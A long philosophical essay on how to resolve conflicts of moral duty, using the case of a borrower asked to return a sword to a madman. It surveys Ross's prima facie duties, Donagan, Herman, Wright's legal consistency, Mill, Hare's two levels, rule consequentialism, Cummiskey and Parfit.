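One could settle such conflicts in advance by ranking duties in a fixed order, so that a higher duty always prevails over a lower one. If preventing harm ranks above keeping promises, the borrower keeps the sword, and he needs no special wisdom to work this out.

Always putting the prevention of harm before promises gives bad results in other cases. Suppose a sane owner has lent his sword on the solemn promise that he will have it back for his father's funeral. On the day, the borrower could spare a neighbour an hour's toothache by going to the apothecary instead. This rule would require him to go to the apothecary, but a rule that always put promises first would require returning the madman's sword. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) concluded that neither order can be right in every case. He thought that keeping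 a promise normally comes before doing good, but not when the promise is fairly trivial and the good is very great.

A defender of rankings could divide the duties more finely, so that preventing serious harm comes first, then keeping important promises, then preventing mild harm. This handles both sword cases. But new cases will arise, such as a grave but unlikely harm and a promise on which someone's livelihood depends, and whoever extends the ranking has to decide each case before adding it.

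Broader categories of duty are no easier to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence lawyer who has learned from her client where a dead body is. Like anyone else, she seems to have a duty to tell the family, but her role gives her a duty to keep the client's secret. In some cases the duties of a role seem stronger than the duties everyone shares, and in others they seem weaker.

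Hanna, in *A Theory of Human Dignity, #9*, ranks principles on three levels. The top level contains Kant's formulas of the categorical imperative, which nobody may ever violate. The middle level contains principles such as not lying, which hold for human beings other things being equal. The lowest level contains the duties of a particular person in a particular situation. Hanna accepts that middle-level principles really conflict, sometimes tragically, but holds that a person never has more than one duty in a situation. To find that duty, the person should choose the principle that is the lesser evil, meaning the one most faithful to the categorical imperative.

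Hanna compares this to logics that tolerate a local contradiction without letting everything follow from it. The comparison explains how the supreme principle could still hold when the principles below it conflict. It doesn't help the borrower choose, because returning what one has borrowed and protecting people both belong to the middle level. Hanna relies on moral judgement to find the lesser evil and admits that this may be almost impossibly difficult, for example when a suffering parent asks for help in dying. Two borrowers who disagree about the sword will probably also disagree about which act is more faithful to the categorical imperative.

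### Ross and the considered opinion

Ross built his theory around this kind of judgement. He introduced the term "prima facie duty" for a feature an act has by being of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise. An act with this feature would be a duty if it weren't also of some other morally significant kind. Returning the sword tends to be right because it keeps a promise, and wrong because it puts a weapon in a madman's hands. Whether it is the borrower's actual duty depends on everything morally relevant about the act.

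Ross suggested that prima facie duties come from promises, from wrongs we have done and from services others have done us. He also listed duties of justice, of helping others, of improving ourselves and of not injuring anyone, but he didn't claim the list was complete. He thought the duty not to injure was generally more binding than the duty to help, since we don't think it right to steal from one person to give alms to another.

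Ross says that a person with conflicting prima facie duties should study the situation until he forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one of them is more pressing. That one is then his duty. The borrower will surely conclude that he should keep the sword, because handing it over comes close to injuring people and a delay would do the owner little harm. He still has a prima facie duty to return it. Ross regretted that "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, because he meant an objective fact about the situation.

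The borrower considers more than the total benefits when forming his opinion. Ross imagines that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. He thinks hardly anyone would find it self-evident that the promise should be broken. In his view, only a much larger difference would justify breaking it, because making a promise creates a new relation to a particular person.

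This resembles Kant's account of grounds of obligation, since for Ross too only one of the competing considerations becomes a duty. But Kant derived every duty from a single principle and treated a ground rather like a proof, so an insufficient one establishes nothing. Ross's prima facie duties don't derive from anything, including one another, and each still has weight when others outweigh it. The danger to the borrower's neighbours and the danger to the owner may therefore together outweigh his promise. Ross could also let a rich creditor wait for his money if a friend's distress was great enough, which Kant refused to do.

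Ross was less confident about particular decisions than about general principles. He thought it as self-evident as a mathematical axiom that keeping a promise is prima facie right. But an act that keeps a promise may still be wrong because of its other features, whereas a triangle with two equal sides must have two equal angles whatever else is true of it. Ross compared judging an act to judging a poem. A reader can see that the imagery is good and the rhythm clumsy, but no rule lets her deduce how beautiful the whole poem is.

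Critics complain that this gives people no procedure. John Rawls described theories with several first principles as having "no explicit method, no priority rules" for weighing them. If two honest borrowers study the same situation and reach opposite opinions, Ross has no test to show which is mistaken. Ross argued that it is more important for a moral theory to fit the facts than to be simple. He also pointed out that we never know which choices will benefit us in the long run, yet we do better by thinking about them than by acting on a whim.

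This is a good reply to anyone who prefers a fixed order, because a procedure that sends the borrower to the apothecary is worse than having no procedure. It is less satisfying when people have to justify their decisions to each other. Once the owner has recovered, he may want to know why his friend thought the danger was great enough, and "it seemed so on reflection" doesn't explain much. The borrower can at least describe the features of the situation that persuaded him, as a critic can point to lines in the poem.

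Carey, in *When Worlds (moral & causal) Collide*, makes a different objection, that nothing is gained by calling the losing duty "prima facie". Someone who misses dinner with a friend because of a more urgent duty owes the friend an explanation and an apology, just as if he had broken an actual duty. Carey would say that he did break one but should not be blamed for it. This explains the apology, but Ross's term also helps with the earlier decision about which duty to follow. Ross can tell a borrower which of two acts is his duty, while Carey would have to say that both are.

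### Can everyone simply refrain?

Alan Donagan thought that a sound moral system wouldn't need such weighing, and defended this view in *The Theory of Morality* (1977) and a 1984 paper, *Consistency in Rationalist Moral Systems*. He argued, as Rajczi later did, that a person can obey all prohibitions on acting at once by refraining. Positive duties, such as helping others, could still conflict with prohibitions, but Donagan held that one may not do evil so that good may come of it. A duty to help therefore applies only if one can help by permissible means.

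On this approach, the borrower doesn't have to weigh the promise against the danger. He has a duty to return the sword and a duty not to arm a man who would kill with it, so he doesn't return it. An objector could reply that withholding other people's property is also forbidden, and that the borrower withholds the sword by doing nothing. He would then break a prohibition whether or not he returned it.

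Donagan's answer was that moral rules hold absolutely but contain tacit conditions, which account for their apparent exceptions. The prohibition on withholding property might apply only when the owner is fit to have it. That seems a reasonable condition for loans. But if the borrower needs this condition to avoid a conflict of duties, his ability to refrain is not enough to remove the conflict.

Donagan's exception for people who bring a conflict on themselves, like the innkeeper who knowingly promises his last bed twice, has a precedent in Thomas Aquinas. Medieval theologians and church lawyers argued about whether anyone could be "perplexed", meaning unable to avoid sin. According to Dougherty's *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, the commentators on Gratian's *Decretum*, a collection of church law, dismissed such dilemmas as illusions caused by people's foolishness. Aquinas took them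 more seriously. He held that a person could be perplexed, but only because of an earlier fault.

In one of Aquinas's examples, a vain man sins if he gives alms in order to be admired, and also sins if he fails to give the alms he owes. He can avoid both sins by giving up his vanity. The innkeeper who sold his bed twice can't solve his problem by repenting, because he would still have only one bed. Donagan didn't think this was a defect in a moral system, since someone who breaks one of its rules can't expect to be able to keep all the others.

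But people break moral rules so often that a system with no further guidance for them would be of limited use. Philosophers use the term "contrary-to-duty imperatives" for instructions to someone who has already done wrong. As the previous section explained, Thomas Hill insists that morality must still provide guidance on how the guilty innkeeper can act rightly tonight. Donagan could advise the innkeeper to give the bed to the traveller who is ill, but Donagan would then be comparing the two claims much as Ross does.

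In *Real dilemmas and conscience*, Pruss (2014) argues that if conscience is binding, wrongdoers aren't the only people who can face dilemmas. A second innkeeper could have the same choices and beliefs as the guilty one but have done nothing wrong, perhaps because he has a vivid false memory of making the second promise. His conscience would require the same things of him as the guilty man's does. If people are bound to do what their conscience requires, he is in a dilemma too. A follower of Aquinas could reply that a mistaken conscience excuses someone who obeys it but doesn't create a duty to the second traveller. This seems plausible, since the innkeeper's false memory doesn't give a traveller a claim to a bed he was never promised. But the reply depends on a weaker view of conscience than the one Pruss starts from.

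The case of the innkeeper with the fallen roof tests Donagan's view without relying on false memories, because the innkeeper really did make two promises, both in good faith. Donagan can again appeal to tacit conditions, but it is hard to find the right one. An exception for clashing promises would release the innkeeper from both, as happened when he tried to write such an exception into his maxim. A condition that he must be able to keep the promise would release him from neither, because he can keep either one.

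A better condition is that each traveller gets the bed unless it goes to someone with an equal claim. The innkeeper must then give it to one of the travellers, and they might well have agreed to this if asked. But nobody asked them, and people find it easier to believe that the promises included this condition if they are already convinced that an innocent person can't have conflicting duties.

Refraining also helps only if it is permitted. A lifeguard who stays in her chair while a swimmer drowns has still done wrong. *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, a review of Dougherty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, recounts a purer example from William of Ockham. Suppose that God commanded us to hate him. Natural law requires us both to love God and to obey his commands, so someone who neither loved nor hated God would violate both duties.

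Donagan would deny that the lifeguard's duty is absolute. If she could reach the swimmer only by drowning someone else, she would have to let the swimmer drown and would do no wrong. Most people would agree. But someone who believes in an absolute prohibition on letting one's own children die, of the kind the previous section discussed, won't accept that a parent can always avoid wrongdoing by refraining from acting. Donagan's system is consistent partly because it contains no such prohibition, so we can't infer from its consistency that no such prohibition exists.

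### Duties to deliberate

Ross and Donagan both treat the borrower's duty as a duty to do something, and in 1930 Ross took this quite literally. He held that someone who posts a borrowed book back to its owner has done his duty if it arrives, however carelessly he wrapped it, but must send another copy if it gets lost, however careful he was. By 1939, under the influence of the philosopher H. A. Prichard, Ross had come to think that the duty was only to try.

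Barbara Herman develops a more thoroughly Kantian version of this idea in her essay *Obligation and Performance* (1990). On her view, duties govern how people deliberate and what they will. The borrower must give proper weight to his friend's claim and to his neighbours' safety, and act on a maxim that takes account of both. He can do this even though he can't both hand over the sword and keep it. So failing to perform one of the acts is not by itself a breach of duty.

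Herman (2024), in *Duty and Deontology*, describes a duty as a set of instructions for deliberation that protects some value, above all people's capacity to act as moral agents. Some of these instructions are strict and others leave room for discretion, but she denies that the strict ones always come first. Protecting someone's privacy, for instance, can sometimes justify breaking a promise or telling an untruth. She also thinks the duty to keep promises has built-in exemptions for disasters and threats to life, which would cover the sword example.

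Herman pays more attention than Ross or Donagan to what happens before and after the choice. She thinks people should often talk to those their actions will affect, including about the risk of being unable to keep a promise. An innkeeper with an old roof might mention the roof when he takes a booking, so that the traveller can decide whether to rely on him. The borrower can't have a useful conversation with his friend tonight, but he can look after the sword, tell the family where it is, and explain himself when the friend recovers.

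One may object that the borrower promised to return the sword, not just to deliberate well about returning it. If careful deliberation were enough, he could deliberate for years and never return it. Herman can fairly answer that a borrower who keeps the sword after his friend has recovered no longer gives the friend's claim its proper weight. His duty continues through the crisis and requires him to return the sword once it is safe. This answer works less well for the innkeeper, because the traveller needed a bed tonight and won't need one next week.

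In *Herman vs. Kant*, Hrubiznyi (2025) argues that Herman makes Kant's ethics more usable in complicated situations, but that adapting universal norms to different contexts makes it harder to keep them consistent. Herman thinks the serious danger is two duties that protect incompatible values, rather than two duties that a person can't fulfil together, because people could only trade incompatible values against each other. She hopes that duties can instead support each other, and cites a free health clinic that began to offer financial counselling. Families then made more use of its medical care, including immunisations, apparently because the clinic now treated them as people in charge of their own lives. The example shows that helping people and respecting them can go together, but not that they always do.

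### Laws that officials have to repair

Ross could leave the final decision to each person's considered opinion, but a state that fines and imprisons people needs a firmer basis for its decisions. Kant thought that even people who try to act well will disagree about their rights, so they need a public authority to settle their disputes. Wright draws on this part of Kant's philosophy in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* to explain what should happen when legal duties conflict.

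Wright thinks Kant's denial that duties can collide is false as a description of law. Suppose that one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids them to stop in front of military bases. A local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. A driver who arrives there has two legal duties and can't fulfil both. Wright objects that anyone who insists only one of them was ever a true legal duty is describing how the law ought to be rather than how it is.

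Wright therefore reads Kant's claim as requiring enforceable laws to be consistent. When they conflict, officials have to expose the conflict and amend the law. In another example, one statute requires punishing anyone who intentionally kills, a second forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. A court could exempt minors from the first statute, exempt intentional killing from the second, or declare that one statute takes priority.

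Wright therefore criticises logics that let both duties stand and only prevent absurd conclusions from following, because the court still doesn't know whether to punish the minor. A sceptical default logic also leaves this undecided. Wright prefers a logic that lists the consistent alternatives and then requires someone to choose one. The proposal is for programming autonomous machines, but a human judge also needs to reach a decision.

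Wright's related paper *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* explains why enforcement makes such a difference. Punishing people for breaking one of two contradictory duties would be arbitrary, and nobody could consent to it. Until the law is amended, officials may not rightfully enforce either duty. The driver at the military base may therefore stop or drive on, and a police officer would wrong the driver by issuing a fine for either choice. Nobody may force other people to fulfil ethical duties, so these duties needn't form a consistent system in the same way. Wright allows, for example, that an ethical duty to save a drowning child should prevail over a strict duty to keep a lunch appointment.

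The paper also holds that it doesn't matter how the law resolves a conflict between two strict legal duties, as long as it follows due process. Suppose five people are illegally crossing a motorway and a self-driving car can't brake in time. It can hit them, or it can swerve and kill a motorcyclist. If manufacturers must pay for every death regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, because one death costs less than five. If victims who were at fault can't recover damages, manufacturers will program it to stay on course and kill the five. The paper regards both legal rules as rightfully enforceable.

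The idea that five people should live or die depending on their state's rule on damages is uncomfortable. Under a consistent law, the manufacturer knows what it will have to pay, but that doesn't show that the car does the right thing. Wright does require laws to respect fundamental rights and have at least a minimal rational justification. Within those limits, Wright thinks that even an unjust law can create a moral duty to obey it.

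A legislature could resolve the borrower's legal conflict either by exempting dangerously mad owners from the law on returning deposits or by exempting returned deposits from the law against arming such owners. The second amendment would legally require him to hand over the sword. On Wright's reading of Kant, he would then have to obey unless the law violated his neighbours' fundamental rights, which a law requiring him to arm their attacker very probably would.

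## How do consequentialists answer?

John Stuart Mill thought that a person with conflicting duties needs a reason to choose between them, and that utilitarians can provide one because they judge conduct by its effect on the general happiness. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he admits that "unequivocal cases of conflicting obligation" arise in every moral system, including his own. He attributes them to the complexity of human affairs, which prevents anyone from framing rules of conduct that need no exceptions.

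### Mill's umpire

Mill argues that if all moral obligations come from utility, people can appeal to utility when two obligations conflict. In other systems, he says, each moral law has its own authority, so there is "no common umpire entitled to interfere between them", and arguments about which law comes first are little better than sophistry. He suspects that people who make these arguments usually rely on utility without admitting it, and are otherwise free to follow their own desires.

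This complaint fits Ross better than Kant, who, like Mill, had a single first principle. But the universal law test doesn't rank the maxims that pass it, so it can't show which of two duties matters more. With utility, people can at least try to compare amounts.

Ross could reply that the convenience of having an umpire is no evidence that one exists. Mill therefore needs a separate argument that happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake, and he attempts one in his fourth chapter. Without it, he has shown only that conflicts would be easier to settle if utilitarianism were true.

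Mill's discussion of lying illustrates how utility can settle a conflict between duties. He thinks any departure from the truth weakens the trust that social life depends on, so a lie told for convenience does far more harm than good. But he allows a lie that keeps information from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, if nothing else would save a person from great and undeserved harm. This exception would cover lying to the murderer at the door. Kant also cared about trust, but he didn't let the householder weigh it against his friend's life. Mill wants people to weigh the two, and to define the limits of the exception so that it doesn't spread.

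### The sword in numbers

The table below compares the harm the borrower can expect from each of his options. All the figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| | Return the sword | Keep the sword |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the owner kills someone with it | 1 in 20 | None |
| Expected harm, if a killing counts as 10,000 units | 500 | 0 |
| Owner's distress at not getting it back | 0 | 20 |
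| Damage to people's trust in borrowers | 0 | 30 |
| Total expected harm | 500 | 50 |

The borrower should keep the sword, because the expected harm of returning it is ten times that of keeping it. The two options would be equally bad if the chance of a killing were 1 in 200. If the owner is sane and the chance is one in a million, the expected harm of returning the sword is a hundredth of a unit, so the borrower should give it back.

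The same method handles the promise to return a sword in time for a funeral. Breaking this promise might do 50 units of harm and an hour's toothache might do 2, so the borrower should keep his word. No fixed ranking of promises and harm gave the right answer in both cases. Two borrowers who disagree can also say exactly what they disagree about, such as whether the chance of a killing is 1 in 20 or 1 in 500.

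Real borrowers don't have a table like this, however, and nobody knows whether a death is five hundred or five million times as bad as an owner's distress. A borrower who has grown fond of the sword can easily persuade himself that his friend is dangerous. Ross's objection about the 1,001 units of good also remains, because this method requires breaking a promise for any net gain, however small, after counting every effect on trust.

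Mill didn't want people to calculate this way often. He compares moral rules to the almanac that sailors take to sea with its astronomical tables already worked out. Humanity has had its whole history to learn which kinds of action do harm, and people should normally follow the resulting "secondary principles", such as returning what they borrow. They need to consult the first principle only when two secondary principles conflict.

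### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare developed a similar division into a theory of moral thinking. He sets it out in a lecture, *Moral Conflicts* (1978), and gives the full version in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). In an example from the lecture, Hare has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river in Oxford when a lifelong friend from Australia turns up for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. He thinks he ought to keep his promise and also ought to show his friend around.

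Hare explains that both thoughts belong to the intuitive level, where people rely on fairly simple principles absorbed from upbringing and experience. The principles have to be simple enough to learn and general enough to use in new situations. No one could drive a car if they had to work out afresh at every moment what to do with the steering wheel. But simple principles are bound to conflict sometimes, because each depends on different features of a situation. Here one principle applies because Hare has made a promise, and the other because his friend would be bitterly disappointed.

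Hare moves to the critical level to settle the conflict. There he considers the situation in full detail and looks for a judgment he could accept for every situation exactly like it, including those in which he would be one of the children or the friend. He thinks this requirement of universality will lead him to whatever is best overall for everyone affected, which is what an act-utilitarian would choose. Critical principles can be as specific as the situation requires, so they never need to override each other.

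Hare imagines an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would think only at the critical level. He contrasts this with a "prole", who can't think critically at all and gets his principles from other people. Everyone resembles both at different times. How much critical thinking a person should attempt depends on how far they can trust themselves, since people under pressure tend to "cook" the results in their own favour. The borrower who has grown fond of the sword should therefore be especially wary of relying on his own critical thinking about whether to return it.

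People also need critical thinking to choose their intuitive principles, and Hare thinks they should choose them by looking at common cases. If seat belts reduced the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increased it in the other 5 per cent, it would be rational to always wear one. Similarly, "Return what you borrow" is a good principle to teach children even though lenders occasionally go mad.

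Hare objects to settling conflicts as Ross does, by reflecting until one duty seems more pressing. If two intuitions conflict, a third about which is weightier comes from the same upbringing, so using it to judge the others is circular. This is a fair challenge to Ross, but Hare's alternative depends on his claim that the logic of moral words alone requires people to count everyone's interests equally. Someone who doubts this will suspect that Hare has also started from a moral conviction.

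### Guilt at the Berlin Wall

A critic may object that, on this theory, if critical thinking shows that Hare ought to show his friend around Oxford, he never really had a duty to take his children on the picnic, and any guilt towards them is a mistake. Hare rejects the reply that he should feel only regret, as he would if rain had cancelled the picnic. He thinks this is too easy, because someone who could break a promise to his children without a twinge would be a worse person.

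His more serious example is from the film *The Cruel Sea*. The commander of a warship can attack an enemy submarine only by dropping depth charges among shipwrecked survivors. If he lets the submarine go, it will sink more ships. He drops the charges and is in anguish, and we would think less of him if he weren't. In another example, Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty.

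Hare replies that good upbringing attaches strong feelings to simple principles, and these feelings persist even when someone rightly breaks one. We should be glad they do, because people without them would lie and break promises far too often. He even allows that a person who feels guilty about a lie thinks, in one sense, that he ought not to be telling it. That thought belongs to the intuitive level, while the person's judgment that he ought to tell the lie belongs to the critical level.

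This explains why it is good for people to be prone to guilt, but not whether the guilt is ever correct. Guilt could be like a smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast, which nobody would want to make less sensitive even though there is no fire. Bernard Williams thought the innkeeper's guilt was correct, because he still owes something to the traveller he turns away. Hare could add that making amends is another useful principle to teach, so the innkeeper should apologise. But the traveller probably believes that he should apologise because of his promise to her, not because the habit of apologising does good in general.

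Hare's archangel has no need of intuitive principles, so he presumably has none of the guilt that goes with them. In Agamemnon's place, he would be sorry that his daughter was dead, but if the expedition was for the best, he would have no further reason to be troubled. Hare can accept this, because he never recommended that human beings become like archangels. Williams would take it as a sign that the archangel is missing something.

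### Rules chosen for their results

Other consequentialists choose the rules people should follow by their results, and then judge acts by those rules. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, defines rule consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if it is permitted by one of the principles whose acceptance would make things go best. Act consequentialists hold instead that an act is right if and only if the act itself makes things go best.

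Brad Hooker gives the best-known version of rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He asks which code of rules would have the greatest expected value, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. The effort of teaching the code counts too, so the ideal code has to be fairly simple. It includes familiar rules against killing, stealing and breaking promises, and a rule to prevent disasters even if that means breaking other rules.

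The borrower can keep the sword under the disaster rule, because a killing is disastrous. If breaking a promise would do only slightly more good than keeping it, the disaster rule doesn't apply and he should keep the promise, as Ross thought. Hooker therefore avoids the awkward result about 1,001 units. But Hooker doesn't expect rules to replace judgment, and people who face a conflict without a disaster still have to judge which rule matters more. They are in much the same position as Ross's borrower, although they can explain why both rules are worth having.

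A rule consequentialist could instead require people to do whatever has the best results whenever two rules conflict. This would be a dangerous rule to add, because the ideal code surely tells people to do some good for others, and almost any promise can conflict with that. People would end up calculating results nearly all the time.

A better question is which more specific rule would do the most good if people generally accepted it. This helps the innkeeper who carelessly promised his last bed to two travellers and could find no reason to write one exception into his maxim rather than another. If innkeepers always gave the bed to whoever booked first, travellers would know whether they had a bed, and innkeepers couldn't sell it again for a higher price. A rule favouring whoever had walked furthest would encourage travellers to lie. The innkeeper can therefore choose between the exceptions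 by comparing their effects, which a Kantian could not do.

But if some extra detail improves a rule, it is hard to know when to stop adding it. In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), David Lyons argued that once we describe an act completely, we reach the same verdict whether we ask what would happen if everyone did it or what the single act does.

Suppose a lawn can survive ten people walking across it each day but not a hundred. A woman wants to take a short cut, and only three people have crossed so far today. Her crossing would do no harm, but if everyone crossed, the grass would die. Lyons argues that the two cases seem to differ because the description "crossing the lawn" doesn't mention that fewer than ten people have already crossed, which affects the results. If everyone crossed in those circumstances, ten people would cross each day and the grass would survive.

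The argument applies generally because acts that are alike in everything that affects their results have the same results. If more people do a beneficial act in the same circumstances, the benefit multiplies and can't become a harm. In the invented table, keeping the sword prevents 450 units of expected harm, so a hundred borrowers in exactly the same circumstances would prevent 45,000 by keeping theirs.

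As Hare notes, rule utilitarianism with unlimitedly detailed rules is no different in practice from act utilitarianism. Hooker avoids this because nobody could teach a whole population a code of unlimited detail. But he then has to explain why someone should obey a simple rule when they can see that doing so will cause harm short of disaster. He can give a reply that Ross would have respected, which is that rule consequentialism fits our considered moral convictions better than act consequentialism does.

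### Promoting what Kant valued

Hare thought that a clear-headed Kantian and a clear-headed utilitarian would agree once they had separated the two levels of thinking. David Cummiskey went further in his article *Kantian Consequentialism* (1990) and a 1996 book with the same title, arguing that Kant's own account of what is valuable should have made Kant a consequentialist.

Cummiskey takes the Formula of Humanity to imply that rational beings have unconditional value. If they do, he argues, people should promote the conditions that rational beings need to live and pursue their ends. These beings all have equal value, so someone who can save either one person or five should save the five. Cummiskey thinks this can hold even if saving them means sacrificing the one. On his view, the person who makes this choice doesn't treat the one as worthless, because she counts him as equal to each of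 the others.

This would give Kantians a way to decide between conflicting duties. The borrower would compare how returning the sword and keeping it would affect people's lives and their ability to choose for themselves. He would keep it to prevent a killing, which would destroy both.

Cummiskey grants that Kant didn't draw this conclusion, but denies that Kant had a good argument against it. In *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law* (1989), he considers Kant's claim that a good will isn't made good by what it accomplishes. He thinks Kant was really arguing against a sophisticated egoism, so Kant's arguments leave open whether duty consists in producing good results. For example, a shopkeeper's motive may determine whether he deserves moral credit without determining which prices are fair.

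Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, responds to a more recent Kantian argument. Korsgaard holds that moral principles must come from the form of practical reasoning, and that a principle of maximising some overall good assumes a particular end from the start. Cummiskey replies that Kant himself derived two ends from practical reason, one's own perfection and the happiness of others, so Kantians can't object to promoting these as effectively as possible merely because they are ends. Kant held that perfect duties limit how we may pursue these ends, but Cummiskey thinks Kantians have to prove this limit, not assume it. His demand is reasonable, given how little support Salam found for the priority of perfect duties.

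Cummiskey also sees no contradiction in willing that everyone act on a consequentialist principle. Someone who wants to promote the good would get more of it if everyone else promoted it too, so the maxim seems to pass on Korsgaard's practical reading. That would make acting on the maxim permissible, but Cummiskey would need a further argument to show it obligatory. Even the permission would conflict with Kant's view that some acts are forbidden however much good they do.

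Dean (2000), in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism*, replies that Cummiskey has an un-Kantian idea of value. Cummiskey first identifies something valuable and then asks how a rational person should respond to it. Dean argues that for Kant, being valuable just means being the object of a certain kind of rational choice. So we can't infer from the value of rational beings that people should promote them. We first have to know how a rational person would choose to treat them. Similarly, someone who values friendship doesn't betray one friend to make two new ones.

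Dean's reply exposes a gap in Cummiskey's argument, but it doesn't show that rational people would refuse to sacrifice one person for five. Allan Gibbard, reviewing Parfit's *On What Matters* in the *London Review of Books*, complains that many Kantians presuppose a moral difference between killing someone and letting him die. If Kant's formulas are supposed to explain our convictions, Kantians have to derive this difference from the formulas. Kleingeld does try to derive it from the ban on using people merely as means.

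Dean also mentions a suggestion that Cummiskey's theory may not be consequentialist. The theory requires people to maximise the conditions for rational agency, not the rational agency that has the greatest value, and it treats duties to oneself differently from duties to others. If so, Cummiskey has derived an unusual set of Kantian duties, and the borrower can't assume that they will never conflict.

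### Principles that everyone could will

Parfit tried to reach consequentialism from the universal law test instead. He thought the test needed revising first, because it fails to condemn people who profit from an injustice that is already universal. His example is a white hotel owner in the segregated American South who excludes black guests. The owner could will that every hotel owner do the same, since they already do, and nobody would exclude him. To fix this, Parfit asks what everyone could rationally will, including the people who are mistreated. He doesn't claim that Kant meant this. By his count, Kant states the formula in nearly twenty ways, none of which mention what everyone could will.

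Parfit's mature argument appears in *On What Matters* (2011). Simplified, it runs as follows:

1. People ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. A person can rationally will whatever she has sufficient reason to will.
3. Some principles are "optimific", which means that things would go best if everyone accepted them. From an impartial point of view, everyone has most reason to choose these.
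4. Nobody has personal reasons strong enough to make this choice irrational.
5. For any significantly different set of principles, somebody would lack sufficient reason to choose it.
6. So the optimific principles are the only ones that everyone could rationally will, and people ought to follow them.

The conclusion is a form of rule consequentialism. By "best" Parfit means what everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to want, which need not be the greatest total happiness. In *Responses* (2017), he still held that the revised formula succeeds, but only because it supports rule consequentialism.

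The borrower's case is easy under this formula. The neighbours have every reason to will that people keep weapons from dangerous owners. The owner has sufficient reason to will it too, because he loses little and might otherwise become a killer. Everyone could therefore will this principle, but the neighbours could hardly will one that required returning weapons to dangerous owners.

Parfit saw that his formula could also go wrong. It works only if there is usually exactly one relevant principle that everyone could rationally choose. If there were none, the formula would condemn too many acts, much as the universal law test would in a double failure. If everyone could rationally choose either of two seriously conflicting principles, it would permit too many acts. Parfit wasn't worried about choices between similar principles, such as giving the innkeeper's bed to the first traveller who booked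 or to the first who paid, because people could settle these in some other way.

Kantians have attacked the fourth step most directly. Suppose the optimific principles would permit pushing one person off a footbridge to save five, and a woman knows she will be the one pushed. Parfit thinks she could rationally accept this, because many more people would live if everyone accepted the principle. Otsuka (2009), in *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, disputes Parfit's claim that the people choosing would have no decisive reasons to prefer principles that prohibit harming. If the woman has a decisive reason to insist on a prohibition, not everyone could will the optimific principles, and the argument fails.

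It doesn't seem irrational for her to give up her life for five strangers. People sometimes do this, and we admire them. But she may reasonably object to a principle that allows others to take her life without asking her, and Parfit can't dismiss this objection just by pointing out that sacrificing oneself is rational.

A deeper objection concerns the source of Parfit's reasons. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory'*, observe that Kantians claim to construct morality entirely out of a procedure of willing, whereas Parfit begins with reasons that no procedure has constructed. *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing* (2012) recommends Onora O'Neill's account of consistent willing as a corrective to Parfit's influence. Her test is whether an agent's willing is consistent, not what people happen to want. A Kantian can therefore accept that Parfit's conclusion follows from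 his premises and still deny that it comes from Kant. Parfit would probably not have minded, since he thought Kant's formula fails without revision.

### When there is no best act

Consequentialists seem to have an easy answer to the claim that there are genuine dilemmas. If a person's only duty is to do what has the best results, she can always fulfil it, because the best available act is by definition available. But this assumes that some act available to her is at least as good as every other.

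Ties are the least troublesome exception. If Sophie can save either child and the results would be equally good, she may save either, and the disjunctive duty that Brink recommended follows directly from the theory. However, the theory can permit too much when outcomes tie. Parfit considers goods that nobody owns or has a special claim to, and that produce the same total benefit however people divide them. An act utilitarian would not object to giving some people nothing. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick found this unacceptable and added a principle of equality to break such ties.

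Values that can't be compared cause consequentialists more difficulty. According to Rajczi, Thomas Nagel argues that moral value has several sources, including utility, justice and ideals of human excellence, which can't be reduced to one another or always compared. A consequentialist who accepts several kinds of value has to allow for such cases. Suppose Sartre's student finds neither fighting the Germans nor staying with his mother better. If the two options were exactly equal, any small advantage, such as a slightly better chance of reaching the front, would decide the matter. If a small advantage doesn't decide it, the options weren't equal, and the student can't compare them on a single scale.

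What the student ought to do then depends on how we define a right act. If an act is right when no alternative is better, both of his options are right. If it must be at least as good as every alternative, neither is right, and he will do wrong whatever he chooses. The two definitions give the same result whenever all the options are comparable, so consequentialists rarely have to choose between them. The first seems preferable, since it would be odd to condemn the student for failing to do something better when nothing better was available. But it leaves him without guidance, which Thomas Hill called a gap.

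Some imaginable choices also have no best option, even though any two options are easy to compare. Suppose a woman can write any number on a card without effort, and a wizard will cure that many headaches. Whatever number she writes, a larger one would have cured more. If she must do what has the best results, she acts wrongly whatever she does, and refusing to write anything is worst of all. This prohibition dilemma arises from the principle of utility itself, Mill's umpire, without any conflict between secondary principles.

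Some consequentialists respond that an act is right if its results are good enough. They must then say how many cured headaches are enough, and why someone may stop there when she could cure more without giving anything up. Others may reply that nobody will ever meet the wizard. In ordinary life, writing takes time and people have finitely many options, so if they can compare them all, some option will be at least as good as every other. The principle of doing what is best is still consistent by Ruth Barcan Marcus's standard, because there are possible worlds in which everyone can obey it.

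### Sidgwick's two principles

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick tried to reduce common-sense morality to a system and concluded that utilitarianism could do this. But he also thought it reasonable for each person to aim at their own greatest happiness, and he couldn't find an argument that made it unreasonable. He called this conflict between utilitarianism and egoism the dualism of practical reason.

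Suppose the mad friend holds a knife to the borrower's throat and threatens to kill him unless he hands over the sword. The borrower knows his friend would use it to kill two neighbours. He should refuse if he aims at the general good, but hand it over if he aims at his own. Sidgwick thought a just God might reward people who sacrificed themselves, so that the two principles would recommend the same act, but he didn't think ethics alone could prove this.

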